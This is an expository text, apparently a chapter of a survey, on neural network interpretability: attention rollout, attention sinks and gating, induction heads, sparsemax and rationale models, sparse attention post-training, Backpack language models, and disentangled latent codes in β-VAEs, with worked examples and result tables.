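After the first layer, the vector at each position already mixes information from several words. A weight in the sixth layer therefore applies to a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such weights back to the input words. For each layer, they average the weights of all heads into one matrix W and mix it equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of the residual stream that stays in place:

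A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.

Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers, so for a network with L layers the rollout is A_L … A₂A₁. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, each entry of this product is a sum over all paths from an input word to a final position. A path's contribution is its weights multiplied together.

In an example with two words and two layers, both positions in the first layer put 0.8 of their weight on the first word. In the second layer, the first position puts 0.8 of its weight on the second, and the second puts 0.6 on itself. Mixing in the identity matrix gives these shares, with the share from the first word or position listed first.

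| Reading position | Layer 1 (A₁) | Layer 2 (A₂) | Rollout (A₂A₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50, 0.50 |

For the first position, the first word's share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. The second-layer map gives the second position a weight of 0.8, but rollout attributes most of the result to the first word, partly because the second position had already attended to that word in the first layer.

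Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, presumably because each position there still holds a single word. On a larger pretrained model that classified film reviews, rollout's advantage nearly disappeared, and both raw weights (0.09) and rollout (0.13) were almost uncorrelated with the input gradients.

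Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors that made [SEP] unimportant. It also omits the feed-forward networks and assumes that exactly half of every vector stays at its own position. Its shares are never negative, and they don't change with the output being explained. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that Abnar and Zuidema had compared rollout with only one other attribution method, raw attention. Its method combines relevance scores with gradients to produce a separate map for each class. Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as post-hoc and warn that it rests on many simplifying assumptions. In a model with a causal mask, for example, it overstates the first few tokens because more positions can attend to them.

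### Attention sinks

In most language models, the first column of the map is the brightest, whatever the text. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7 percent of all attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer. This token is often only a marker that begins every text. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a position that receives this much attention regardless of its content.

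The usual explanation starts from softmax, which forces the weights in each row to add up to 1. A head that copies repeated names, for example, has nothing to copy where no name is repeated, but it must still put all its weight somewhere. Training can solve this by giving one position a value vector close to zero and sending the unneeded weight there. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found such near-zero value vectors at the first token of several models. The [SEP] marker in BERT seems to serve the same purpose.

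Fu and colleagues showed that the sink then works as a volume control. If the value at the sink is zero, the head's output is

(1 − α_sink) × Σⱼ α̃ⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other positions and α̃ⱼ are their weights, rescaled to add up to 1. With a weight of 0.9 on the first token, everything the head gathers from the rest of the text shrinks to a tenth. The bright column therefore indicates how far the head is turned down, and says nothing about the importance of the first word. Anyone who crops out that column and rescales the rest to get a clearer picture loses this information, and a nearly silent head may then look as active as any other.

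*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* supports the idea that sinks absorb unneeded weight. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained the same tiny transformer, with about a million parameters, in two ways. When it had to predict the next token at every position, including many where the context was of little help, the first token received 31.6 percent of the attention. When it was trained to predict only the final answer, the first token received 4.9 percent, and the model answered about equally well. The first token's share ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent across runs of the first kind, but stayed near 5 percent in all three runs of the second.

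### How GPT-2 forms its sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the sink arises in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with three extremely large entries. In later layers, the key matrices convert those entries into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, a constant that each head adds to every query. Since every query contains this constant, every position gives position 1 a high score, regardless of the words.

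Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing it and measuring the average weight that tokens in the second half of a text gave to position 1.

| Change to the network | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three large entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random parts of the key matrices | 0.563 |
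| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Blank out the word vector of the first token | 0.561 |

The last two rows show that GPT-2's sink depends on the position and hardly at all on the token there. Other models form sinks differently. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) moved the start marker to position 8 in two newer models, Llama and Mistral, and the sink moved with it. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and some have no position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore expect that a repair designed for one model's circuit may fail in another model.

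### Whether sinks carry information

Under a causal mask, the first position can read only itself, so it cannot hold information about the text that follows. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) lifted the mask for that position in a single layer, which let it gather information from the whole prompt. For one model that answers questions about images, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3 to 78.6 percent. Later tokens also gave the first position less attention weight. The sink can evidently carry information about the prompt when the mask permits it, but ordinarily it has none. Consistent with this, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports that classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a text's topic from the positions that received the most attention.

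In contrast, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) interprets its results as a sign that the sink's keys carry functional information. Setting a single dimension of the sink's key to zero removed most of the sink and lowered scores on questions about video and sound. However, a key affects only how much weight a position receives. The drop would also be expected if the sink only regulated how strongly other positions contribute, so it is weak evidence that the sink passes on any content.

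Studies disagree more sharply about whether the first token's value vector matters. Fu and colleagues report that setting it to zero barely reduces performance. *Contribution Weights* made the same change in most layers of a Llama model and concluded the opposite. According to that paper, the sink's value vector points against those of ordinary tokens and so cancels noise from many small weights. Both could be right about different models or tasks, but neither result settles whether the value vector matters for sinks in general.

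*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings by distinguishing two kinds of sink. A "no-op" sink has a value near zero, so a head can attend to it and add almost nothing to its output. A "broadcast" sink has a value of ordinary size and passes the same information to many positions, as happened in a small two-layer model trained on a task that required it. Both appear as a bright column in an attention map, so you have to check the values to tell them apart. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists punctuation and other delimiters among the common sinks. A full stop can attend to the sentence before it even under a causal mask, which makes it a more plausible broadcast sink than some other positions.

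### Register tokens, learnable sinks and gates

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They usually have no causal mask, so any patch can collect information from the whole image. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues found that some patches in plain background areas had unusually long vectors. According to the summary in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), the network was reusing patches with little information of their own for internal computation. As a result, a heatmap might highlight empty sky. When Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, which are learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image, the long background vectors disappeared. The computation had moved to the registers and no longer distorted the map of the image.

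A learnable sink does something similar for language models. It adds one trained number, s, to the denominator of softmax:

αⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / (Σₖ exp(xₖ) + exp(s)).

The extra term has no value vector, so any weight it absorbs adds nothing to the output. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting s = 3 lowers the weights to 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and the extra term takes the remaining 0.644. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use this design, and Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in the one they examined.

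The AI company MiniMax had less success with learnable sinks. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, added them to a 10-billion-parameter test model. In some heads the learnable sink absorbed most of the unneeded attention weight, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Learnable sinks also did not consistently improve prediction, so the researchers left them out of the final design.

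Gated attention gives each head a separate way to reduce its output. Qiu and colleagues multiply the head's output Y by a gate computed from the vector x at the reading position, Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(xW), where W is learned, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, in the last column, measures prediction error, so lower is better.

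| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The pattern fits the volume-control account, because the sink nearly vanishes only when a gate can shut one head almost completely for one reading position. A gate on the values cannot do that because it depends on the position being read from. Every gate improved prediction somewhat, including those that left a large sink, so removing the sink cannot be the only reason for the gain.

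The best gate averaged 0.116, meaning it was mostly closed. In the tiny models of Rizwan and colleagues, the gate averaged 0.686 and had no clear effect on the sink. They concluded that their gates had never learned to close and that the test provided little evidence about large models.

Gates make attention maps cleaner, but they also remove information about how much each head contributes. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token is a sign that a head contributes very little. In a gated model, the same head may show a clear pattern among the content words while its gate multiplies the result by almost zero, so the map is misleading unless the gate's value is shown beside it. Gates also don't reduce the number of connections to follow, which further training for sparse attention tries to do.

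### Induction heads: a pattern confirmed by intervention

Kadem and Zheng consider attention maps a good source of hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by intervening on the heads. Many heads with a tidy pattern may not matter much. In one early study they describe, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time, and most removals made little difference.

The pattern did prove reliable for induction heads, which continue "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. To find these heads, researchers feed a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. At each token in the repeat, an induction head puts most of its attention weight on the token that followed the same token the first time, which produces a diagonal stripe in the map. Because the sequence is random, grammar and meaning cannot explain the stripe.

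The stripe shows which tokens the head attends to, but not whether the model's predictions depend on the head. Olsson and colleagues tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by switching off such heads in small attention-only transformers. The models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later tokens. For larger models with feed-forward networks, the study's evidence was mostly correlational.

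Even a confirmed pattern leaves out part of the mechanism. The induction head's map shows the second "Aunt" reading from "Sally", but not why "Sally" received a high score. It scored high because its key contains a record of the preceding word, which the first head in the circuit put there. Only that first head's map shows where the record came from.

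## Attention changed to select fewer inputs or to add up readable parts

Ordinary attention uses softmax, which never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so readers cannot use the attention map to rule out any word. Some researchers have changed attention so that it takes information from only a few positions. Backpack language models still use a weighted sum over the whole text, but each vector in the sum belongs to a single word.

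### Sparsemax: attention weights of exactly zero

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced softmax with a function that can output zeros. Sparsemax takes a list of scores and finds the nearest list of numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. In practice, this means subtracting the same threshold t from every score and replacing negative results with zero:

pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − t),

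where zᵢ is the score of position i, pᵢ is its weight, and t is whatever number makes the weights add up to 1.

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gave weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With sparsemax, t is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. For the closer scores 1, 0.5 and 0, t is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A position gets all the weight under sparsemax if its score is at least 1 higher than every other score.

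Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on natural language inference, using 570,000 sentence pairs. It reached an accuracy of 82.20 percent, against 82.08 percent for softmax and 80.99 percent without attention, so setting some weights to zero didn't reduce accuracy. They also judged the short selections more interpretable, but supported this with only four examples. In one, the first sentence describes a girl in a pink coat playing with a yellow toy golf club, and the second describes her in a blue jacket. The network gave weight only to "a pink coat" and "yellow". The coat is clearly relevant, but "yellow" describes the golf club, and the weights don't show why the network selected it.

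If a position's attention weight is zero, its hidden state adds nothing to the average. The word at that position can still affect the output through other hidden states, because a recurrent encoder mixes information between words.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the words of the text, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). In LSTM classifiers of IMDb film reviews, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Selecting a few hidden states therefore did not mean selecting a few words.

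They also compared attention weights with gradients, as Jain and Wallace had done, but computed the gradients for both the words and the hidden states. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Classifier and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
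| LSTM, newsgroup posts | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With sparsemax, the weights agreed better with the importance of the hidden states in five of the six rows. Part of this gain is automatic, because a hidden state whose score is well below the threshold has both a weight and a gradient of zero. For the words, which are what a reader sees, agreement fell in four rows and rose clearly in only one. When Meister and colleagues tested a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity on IMDb, agreement with the importance of words declined as sparsity increased. They suspect that an encoder followed by sparse attention learns to spread information over more hidden states. They also mention a contrary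 result from 2020, when sparse attention was more useful for explaining decisions by Treviso and Martins' own measure.

### Rationales: passing only selected words to the predictor

One way around the encoder problem is to select words before any layer has mixed them. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) does this with two networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). A predictor then receives only the kept words, called the rationale. The training data contain the correct answers but no examples of good rationales.

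Training the two networks together minimises

(prediction − correct answer)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where zₜ is the mark on word t, and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. The second term charges for every word kept. The third charges for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. In their main experiment λ₂ was twice λ₁, so a phrase of five words in the middle of a text cost 5λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 9λ₁, while five separate words cost 5λ₁ + 10λ₂ = 25λ₁. A mark cannot change gradually from 0 to 1, so the training procedure samples several selections for each text and makes the cheaper ones more likely.

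Lei and colleagues applied the method to beer reviews, whose writers rated the beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the rating for appearance from remarks about taste. To discourage this, they trained on reviews in which the ratings were less closely related. They used about 1,000 reviews with labelled sentences to check whether the selected words came from sentences about the right aspect.

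| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale model | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

Each method selected between 7 and 14 percent of the words. In a separate test that predicted all the ratings at once, a model that kept only a small part of each review was nearly as accurate as one that read all of it.

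A rationale model offers a stronger guarantee than sparsemax because its predictor receives only the selected words, so the predictor's output depends only on those words. However, the selector is an ordinary recurrent network that reads the entire text, and the design doesn't show why it chose one phrase over another.

The selector and predictor can also develop a private code. For example, the selector could work out the rating from the whole review, then keep only a comma if the rating is high and only a full stop if it is low. The predictor could learn during training what each mark means. The training objective would reward this arrangement because the predictions would be accurate and the rationales very short, but a reader would learn nothing about the beer from the punctuation. The high scores in the table make such a crude code unlikely in the beer models. The selector could still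 use a subtler code, such as signalling the rating by which adjective it keeps from the right sentence, and Lei and colleagues did not test for this.

Later rationale models have often kept the joint training that lets the selector and predictor develop a code. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a typical design in which the two networks learn cooperatively and the predictor's error measures how informative a rationale is. One of the comparison methods in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) trains the predictor on full texts first and then freezes it, so it cannot learn a code. But the selector then becomes a post-hoc explanation method, because the predictor works just as well without it.

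### Closing most attention edges in a trained language model

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied selection to every attention layer of a transformer. They further trained finished language models until these had closed almost all of their attention edges, the connections through which one position reads from another in a given attention head.

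Each edge gets a gate Aᵢⱼ, which is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The model draws it at random, with a probability of being open of σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), which uses the same query and key as the attention weight. The head computes its softmax weights αᵢⱼ as usual and then multiplies them by the gates:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

A closed gate blocks the edge completely. A penalty on ordinary softmax weights would only shrink them, and information could still pass through many small weights. The model also doesn't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, so a head can close all its gates and output nothing. That should remove much of the need for an attention sink. Draye and colleagues found that attention to the first token fell almost to zero from the sixth layer onward in their sparse GPT-2, but stayed high in the original.

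The training penalty is the expected number of open edges, or the sum of the gates' probabilities. If the products qᵢ · kⱼ for three edges are 2, 0 and −4, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.02, and the expected number of open edges is 1.40. Training lowers this total by making unneeded edges less likely to open. The number of open edges can vary between heads and between texts, unlike in methods that keep a fixed number for every reading position.

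With nothing to oppose it, the penalty would close every edge. Draye and colleagues therefore set a limit L₀ on the language-modelling loss L, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Training adjusts the model to reduce

expected open edges + μ(L − L₀),

and adjusts the multiplier μ at the same time. If the loss is above the limit, μ rises and accuracy counts for more. If the loss is below it, μ falls and the pressure to close edges grows. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

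| Model | Original loss | Limit on loss | Edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. Compared with the original models, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 2 percent in GPT-2 and 4 percent in OLMo-7B. For a 64-token text, a GPT-2 head had fewer than ten active edges on average, so most positions received no input through it.

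These models also partly avoid the problem that Meister and colleagues found. In their LSTM classifiers, the encoder could mix words freely before the sparse layer. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so making every attention layer sparse restricts this mixing.

### Smaller circuits for copying and other tasks

To find out whether the sparse models were easier to analyse, Draye and colleagues looked for the circuits behind particular tasks. In the copying task, the prompt contains a string of letters ending in S, followed by a comma and the same string without the S. The model should supply the missing S. They replaced the activations of one attention head at a time with those from a corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter changed. They ranked the heads by this change,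 then kept only the top heads active and counted how many they needed to preserve 90 percent of the preference.

The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Its heads also showed the induction-head pattern more clearly, with each token attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance.

Other tasks included completing a sentence with the right person's name and choosing a year later than one already mentioned. Depending on the task and model, the original versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones, and 5.4 to 97 times as many edges. The head counts are better evidence of simpler computation, because training directly minimised the number of edges. Fewer edges are still useful in practice. Draye and colleagues used transcoders, which re-express the feed-forward networks as sparse features, to trace how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of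 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 percent of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. The analysis took minutes instead of hours for graphs of this kind.

However, the sparse model's circuits do not explain the original model. On two tasks, the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only about 40 to 50 percent. For individual edges, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, against 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation. Anyone who wants to rely on the simpler circuits therefore has to use the sparse model in place of the original.

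Barez and colleagues suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant, since performance stays close to the original without them. But the low overlap suggests that further training may have moved some computations to new edges, so the original model may well have needed some of the edges that the sparse one lacks.

Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits are not complete explanations of a model's behaviour. Their method leaves the feed-forward networks dense, and they suggest combining it with other approaches, such as making the model's weights sparse. They don't know whether training with sparse attention from the start would produce different or simpler circuits. Most of their experiments used short texts. In a preliminary test with an 8,192-token context, a sparse 1-billion-parameter model retrieved hidden facts about as accurately as a dense one (0.919 against 0.918 on one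 task), but they did not analyse its circuits. Circuit size measures interpretability only indirectly, and they did not test whether people understood the sparse models better.

### Backpack language models: adding up fixed vectors for each word

Sparse attention reduces the number of edges, but the vectors that travel along them are still hard to interpret. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, restricted the vectors instead. Their models give every word 16 sense vectors, which training sets and which then stay the same in every context. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

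oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ cₗ(xⱼ),

where cₗ(xⱼ) is sense vector number l of the word at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its weight, which is never negative. For each sense number, the weights add up to 1 across the words. The model multiplies oᵢ by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Because the steps between the weights and the scores are linear, we can calculate exactly how much each sense vector contributes to each score. Suppose a model with only two sense vectors per word scores "she" and "he" as the next word after "nurse" and "said". The third column below shows how much each sense vector raises the score of "she" relative to "he".

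| Sense vector | Weight | Effect on "she" relative to "he" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse", first | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| "said", first | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| "nurse", second | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "said", second | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, which makes "she" about three times as likely as "he" (e to the power 1.1). Setting the first sense vector of "nurse" to zero, with the weights unchanged, lowers the sum to −0.1 and makes "she" slightly less likely than "he". Contributions can be negative here even though weights cannot, so the display shows evidence against a word as well as for it.

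The weights come from an ordinary transformer that reads the whole text and is as opaque as any other. A word can therefore affect the output without contributing much to the sum. In "the film was not good", "not" might work mainly by changing the weights on the sense vectors of "good", and a reader who looked only at contributions would underestimate its effect. Hewitt and colleagues expect the weight network to handle negation this way.

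A version of the private-code problem also remains. With enough independent sense vectors, a complex enough weight network could combine them into almost any output vector, whatever the individual vectors seemed to mean. The arithmetic would still be exact, but a reader would learn little from the separate contributions. The design's usefulness depends on whether the sense vectors specialise in something people can recognise.

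Many sense vectors were interpretable. To interpret one, Hewitt and colleagues listed the words whose scores it raised most. For "science", one sense vector raised the scores of "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". Sense vectors with the same number often had similar roles across words. For example, number 12 raised the scores of related words for almost every word. These lists give only a partial view, because every sense vector changes the score of every word in the vocabulary.

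### Editing sense vectors, and what the design costs

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense vector number 10 of many profession words, such as "nurse" and "CEO", favoured the stereotypical pronoun. To measure the bias, they took simple prompts that each mention one profession, divided the probability of the more likely pronoun ("he" or "she") by the probability of the other, and averaged the ratios. An unbiased model would score 1.

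| Model and change | Bias ratio |
|---|---|
| Backpack, unmodified | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense vector 10 set to zero | 2.88 |
| Backpack, sense vector 10 reduced by the best amount for each profession | 2.16 |
| Transformer, unmodified | 7.02 |
| Transformer, gender direction removed from the profession's word vector | 6.72 |

The best edit removed 65 percent of the Backpack's excess over 1. It worked much better than the comparable change to a transformer, which is good evidence that the sense vector affects the output. But sense vector 10 of the profession word was not the only source of the excess, since 35 percent remained.

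In another experiment, they edited the sense vectors of "MacBook" to associate it with "HP" instead of "Apple". The edited model then wrote about the MacBook as an HP product, but they present only sample outputs and no success rate. They also steered the model toward chosen topics by increasing the weights of related sense vectors. This worked at least as well as a slower method for steering transformers, but the unmodified transformer's text scored higher on an automatic measure of quality and diversity.

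A Backpack needs more parameters than the transformer inside it. The largest one had 170 million, with 124 million in the transformer and nearly all the rest in the sense vectors. Its perplexity on held-out web text was 20.1, against 20.2 for an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters. It was better at predicting the last word of passages that require long context (37.5 against 34.9 percent correct) but worse on a test of English grammar (76.3 against 81.9 percent). It also took longer to train. Performance depended heavily on having several sense vectors per word. In a smaller model, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense vector per word to 26.0 with 16.

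Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, but they "believe no architecture is." Some English tokens are fragments of words, and their sense vectors are hard to interpret. The researchers expected this problem to be worse in languages that build words from many parts. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the same weighted sum to Chinese, with single characters as the units. Hewitt and colleagues could not train models larger than 170 million parameters, and left open whether the design could match transformers at larger sizes.

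## How a variational autoencoder can produce latent dimensions people can read

An autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers that holds everything the model keeps about that input. If each number tracked one real property, such as an object's size or position, a person could read those properties from the list. Ordinary training rarely produces such a list, but changing the training loss sometimes does.

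### Encoder, code and decoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a code, for example ten numbers for an image of 4,096 pixels. The decoder builds an approximation of the input from the code alone. Training lowers the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and this approximation, and needs no labels. The possible codes make up the latent space, and each number in a code is a latent dimension.

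Compression forces the encoder to keep the information that helps most with rebuilding the input, but it doesn't determine how the encoder arranges that information. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives an example with faces. An ideal code might hold the direction of the head (a), the brightness of the skin (s) and the length of the hair (h). The encoder could just as well output 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h and two similar mixtures. This only rotates the three-dimensional code, so the decoder can undo it exactly and the reconstruction error stays the same, even though none of the three numbers has a meaning of its own.

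### A mean, a spread and a penalty

In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder gives two numbers for each latent dimension j: a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ, which is a standard deviation. The value that reaches the decoder is partly random:

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ ε,

where ε comes from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small spread passes the mean on precisely, while a large one buries it in noise.

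If the loss contained only the reconstruction error, the encoder would shrink every spread towards zero to get rid of the noise. The VAE loss therefore includes a penalty for departing from the standard normal distribution:

loss = reconstruction error + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1).

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. For a dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalty is ½ × (1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.82 nats.

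| Mean | Standard deviation | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 |

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that the average penalty over a dataset is an upper limit on how much information the code can transmit per input. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information, because the decoder receives the same kind of noise whatever the input.

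### Collapsed dimensions

Using a dimension lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose that, for a typical face, coding hair length adds 0.82 nats to the penalty and reduces the reconstruction error by 0.5 nats. The total loss is then lower if the encoder gives that dimension mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every face, and the decoder ignores it. Researchers say such a dimension has collapsed.

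Rolínek and colleagues found that the dimensions of β-VAEs, a variant of the VAE, fall quite sharply into two groups: active ones with small spreads and collapsed ones filled with noise. On five image and synthetic datasets, a simplified penalty that assumes this division stayed within 3 percent of the true penalty for at least 90 percent of training.

Collapse makes a code shorter and so easier to read. But a factor's effect on the loss depends on how much it helps reconstruct the input, which can differ from its importance to people. A small lesion changes few pixels of a medical scan, so a VAE might leave it out of the code and still reconstruct the scan well.

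### β-VAE: a heavier penalty

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the penalty by a constant:

loss = reconstruction error + β × penalty.

With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the dimension that added 0.82 nats to the loss adds 3.27. The encoder has to transmit less information, either by widening the spreads or by letting more dimensions collapse. Higgins and colleagues expected this pressure to favour an efficient code with statistically independent dimensions, which would separate the factors of variation if those were also independent.

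They tested the idea on a dataset now known as dSprites, which contains 737,280 small black-and-white images of a heart, an oval or a square in different positions, sizes and rotations. To score a code, they chose one factor, such as size, and made pairs of images that shared it but varied at random in the others. They encoded many of these pairs and averaged the absolute difference between the two codes in each dimension. They then trained a simple linear classifier to identify the shared factor from these averages. If one dimension tracks size, it should differ little within pairs of equal size, which makes the shared factor easy to identify.

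The classifier was right 99.2 percent of the time with β = 4 and 61.6 percent with an ordinary VAE. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older linear method, reached 84.9 percent. On photographs of celebrities, changing the ordinary VAE's dimension for head direction also changed the person's expression and gender, while a β-VAE separated head direction from both.

Raising β can make the latent dimensions easier to read, but Higgins and colleagues reported that it also blurred the reconstructed images and lost some factors that change only a few pixels. Disentanglement improves as β rises, then declines when the code has too little capacity to represent the factors separately. The sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing β. Higgins and colleagues recommend using labels for some of the factors or, without labels, inspecting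 the decoder's images.

A higher β doesn't always help. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that using a β-VAE for traffic scenarios did not improve the separation of known quantities such as starting speed.

### Why the dimensions can line up with real factors

Rotating a code does not change the reconstruction error, and the standard normal distribution is the same in every direction. It is therefore surprising that VAEs favour any particular set of axes.

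Burgess and colleagues suggested that factors separate because some help reconstruction more than others. They gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites and slowly raised the amount of information it could transmit. At 3.1 nats the rebuilt images showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Transmitting position precisely and size roughly requires a different spread for each, and the model can only set one spread per dimension.

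Rolínek and colleagues argued this last point mathematically. The usual VAE is "diagonal", which means the noise in each dimension is independent of the noise in the others. In two dimensions, the noise around a code forms an ellipse that can stretch along either axis but cannot tilt. Engineers chose this form mainly because it makes the calculations easier, hence the "by accident" in the paper's title.

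In one of their examples, a linear decoder turns two latent values x and y into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Since 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, noise adds an average squared error of

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ².

When spreads are small, the penalty depends almost entirely on their product. If the product is 0.01, the error is lowest, at 0.245, with spreads of about 0.05 for x and 0.20 for y, so the model encodes the influential dimension more precisely. Rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match changes the error to 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², and its lowest value for the same product is 0.524. The two versions would reconstruct equally well without noise, but noise gives the rotated one more than twice the error because both of its dimensions need high precision.

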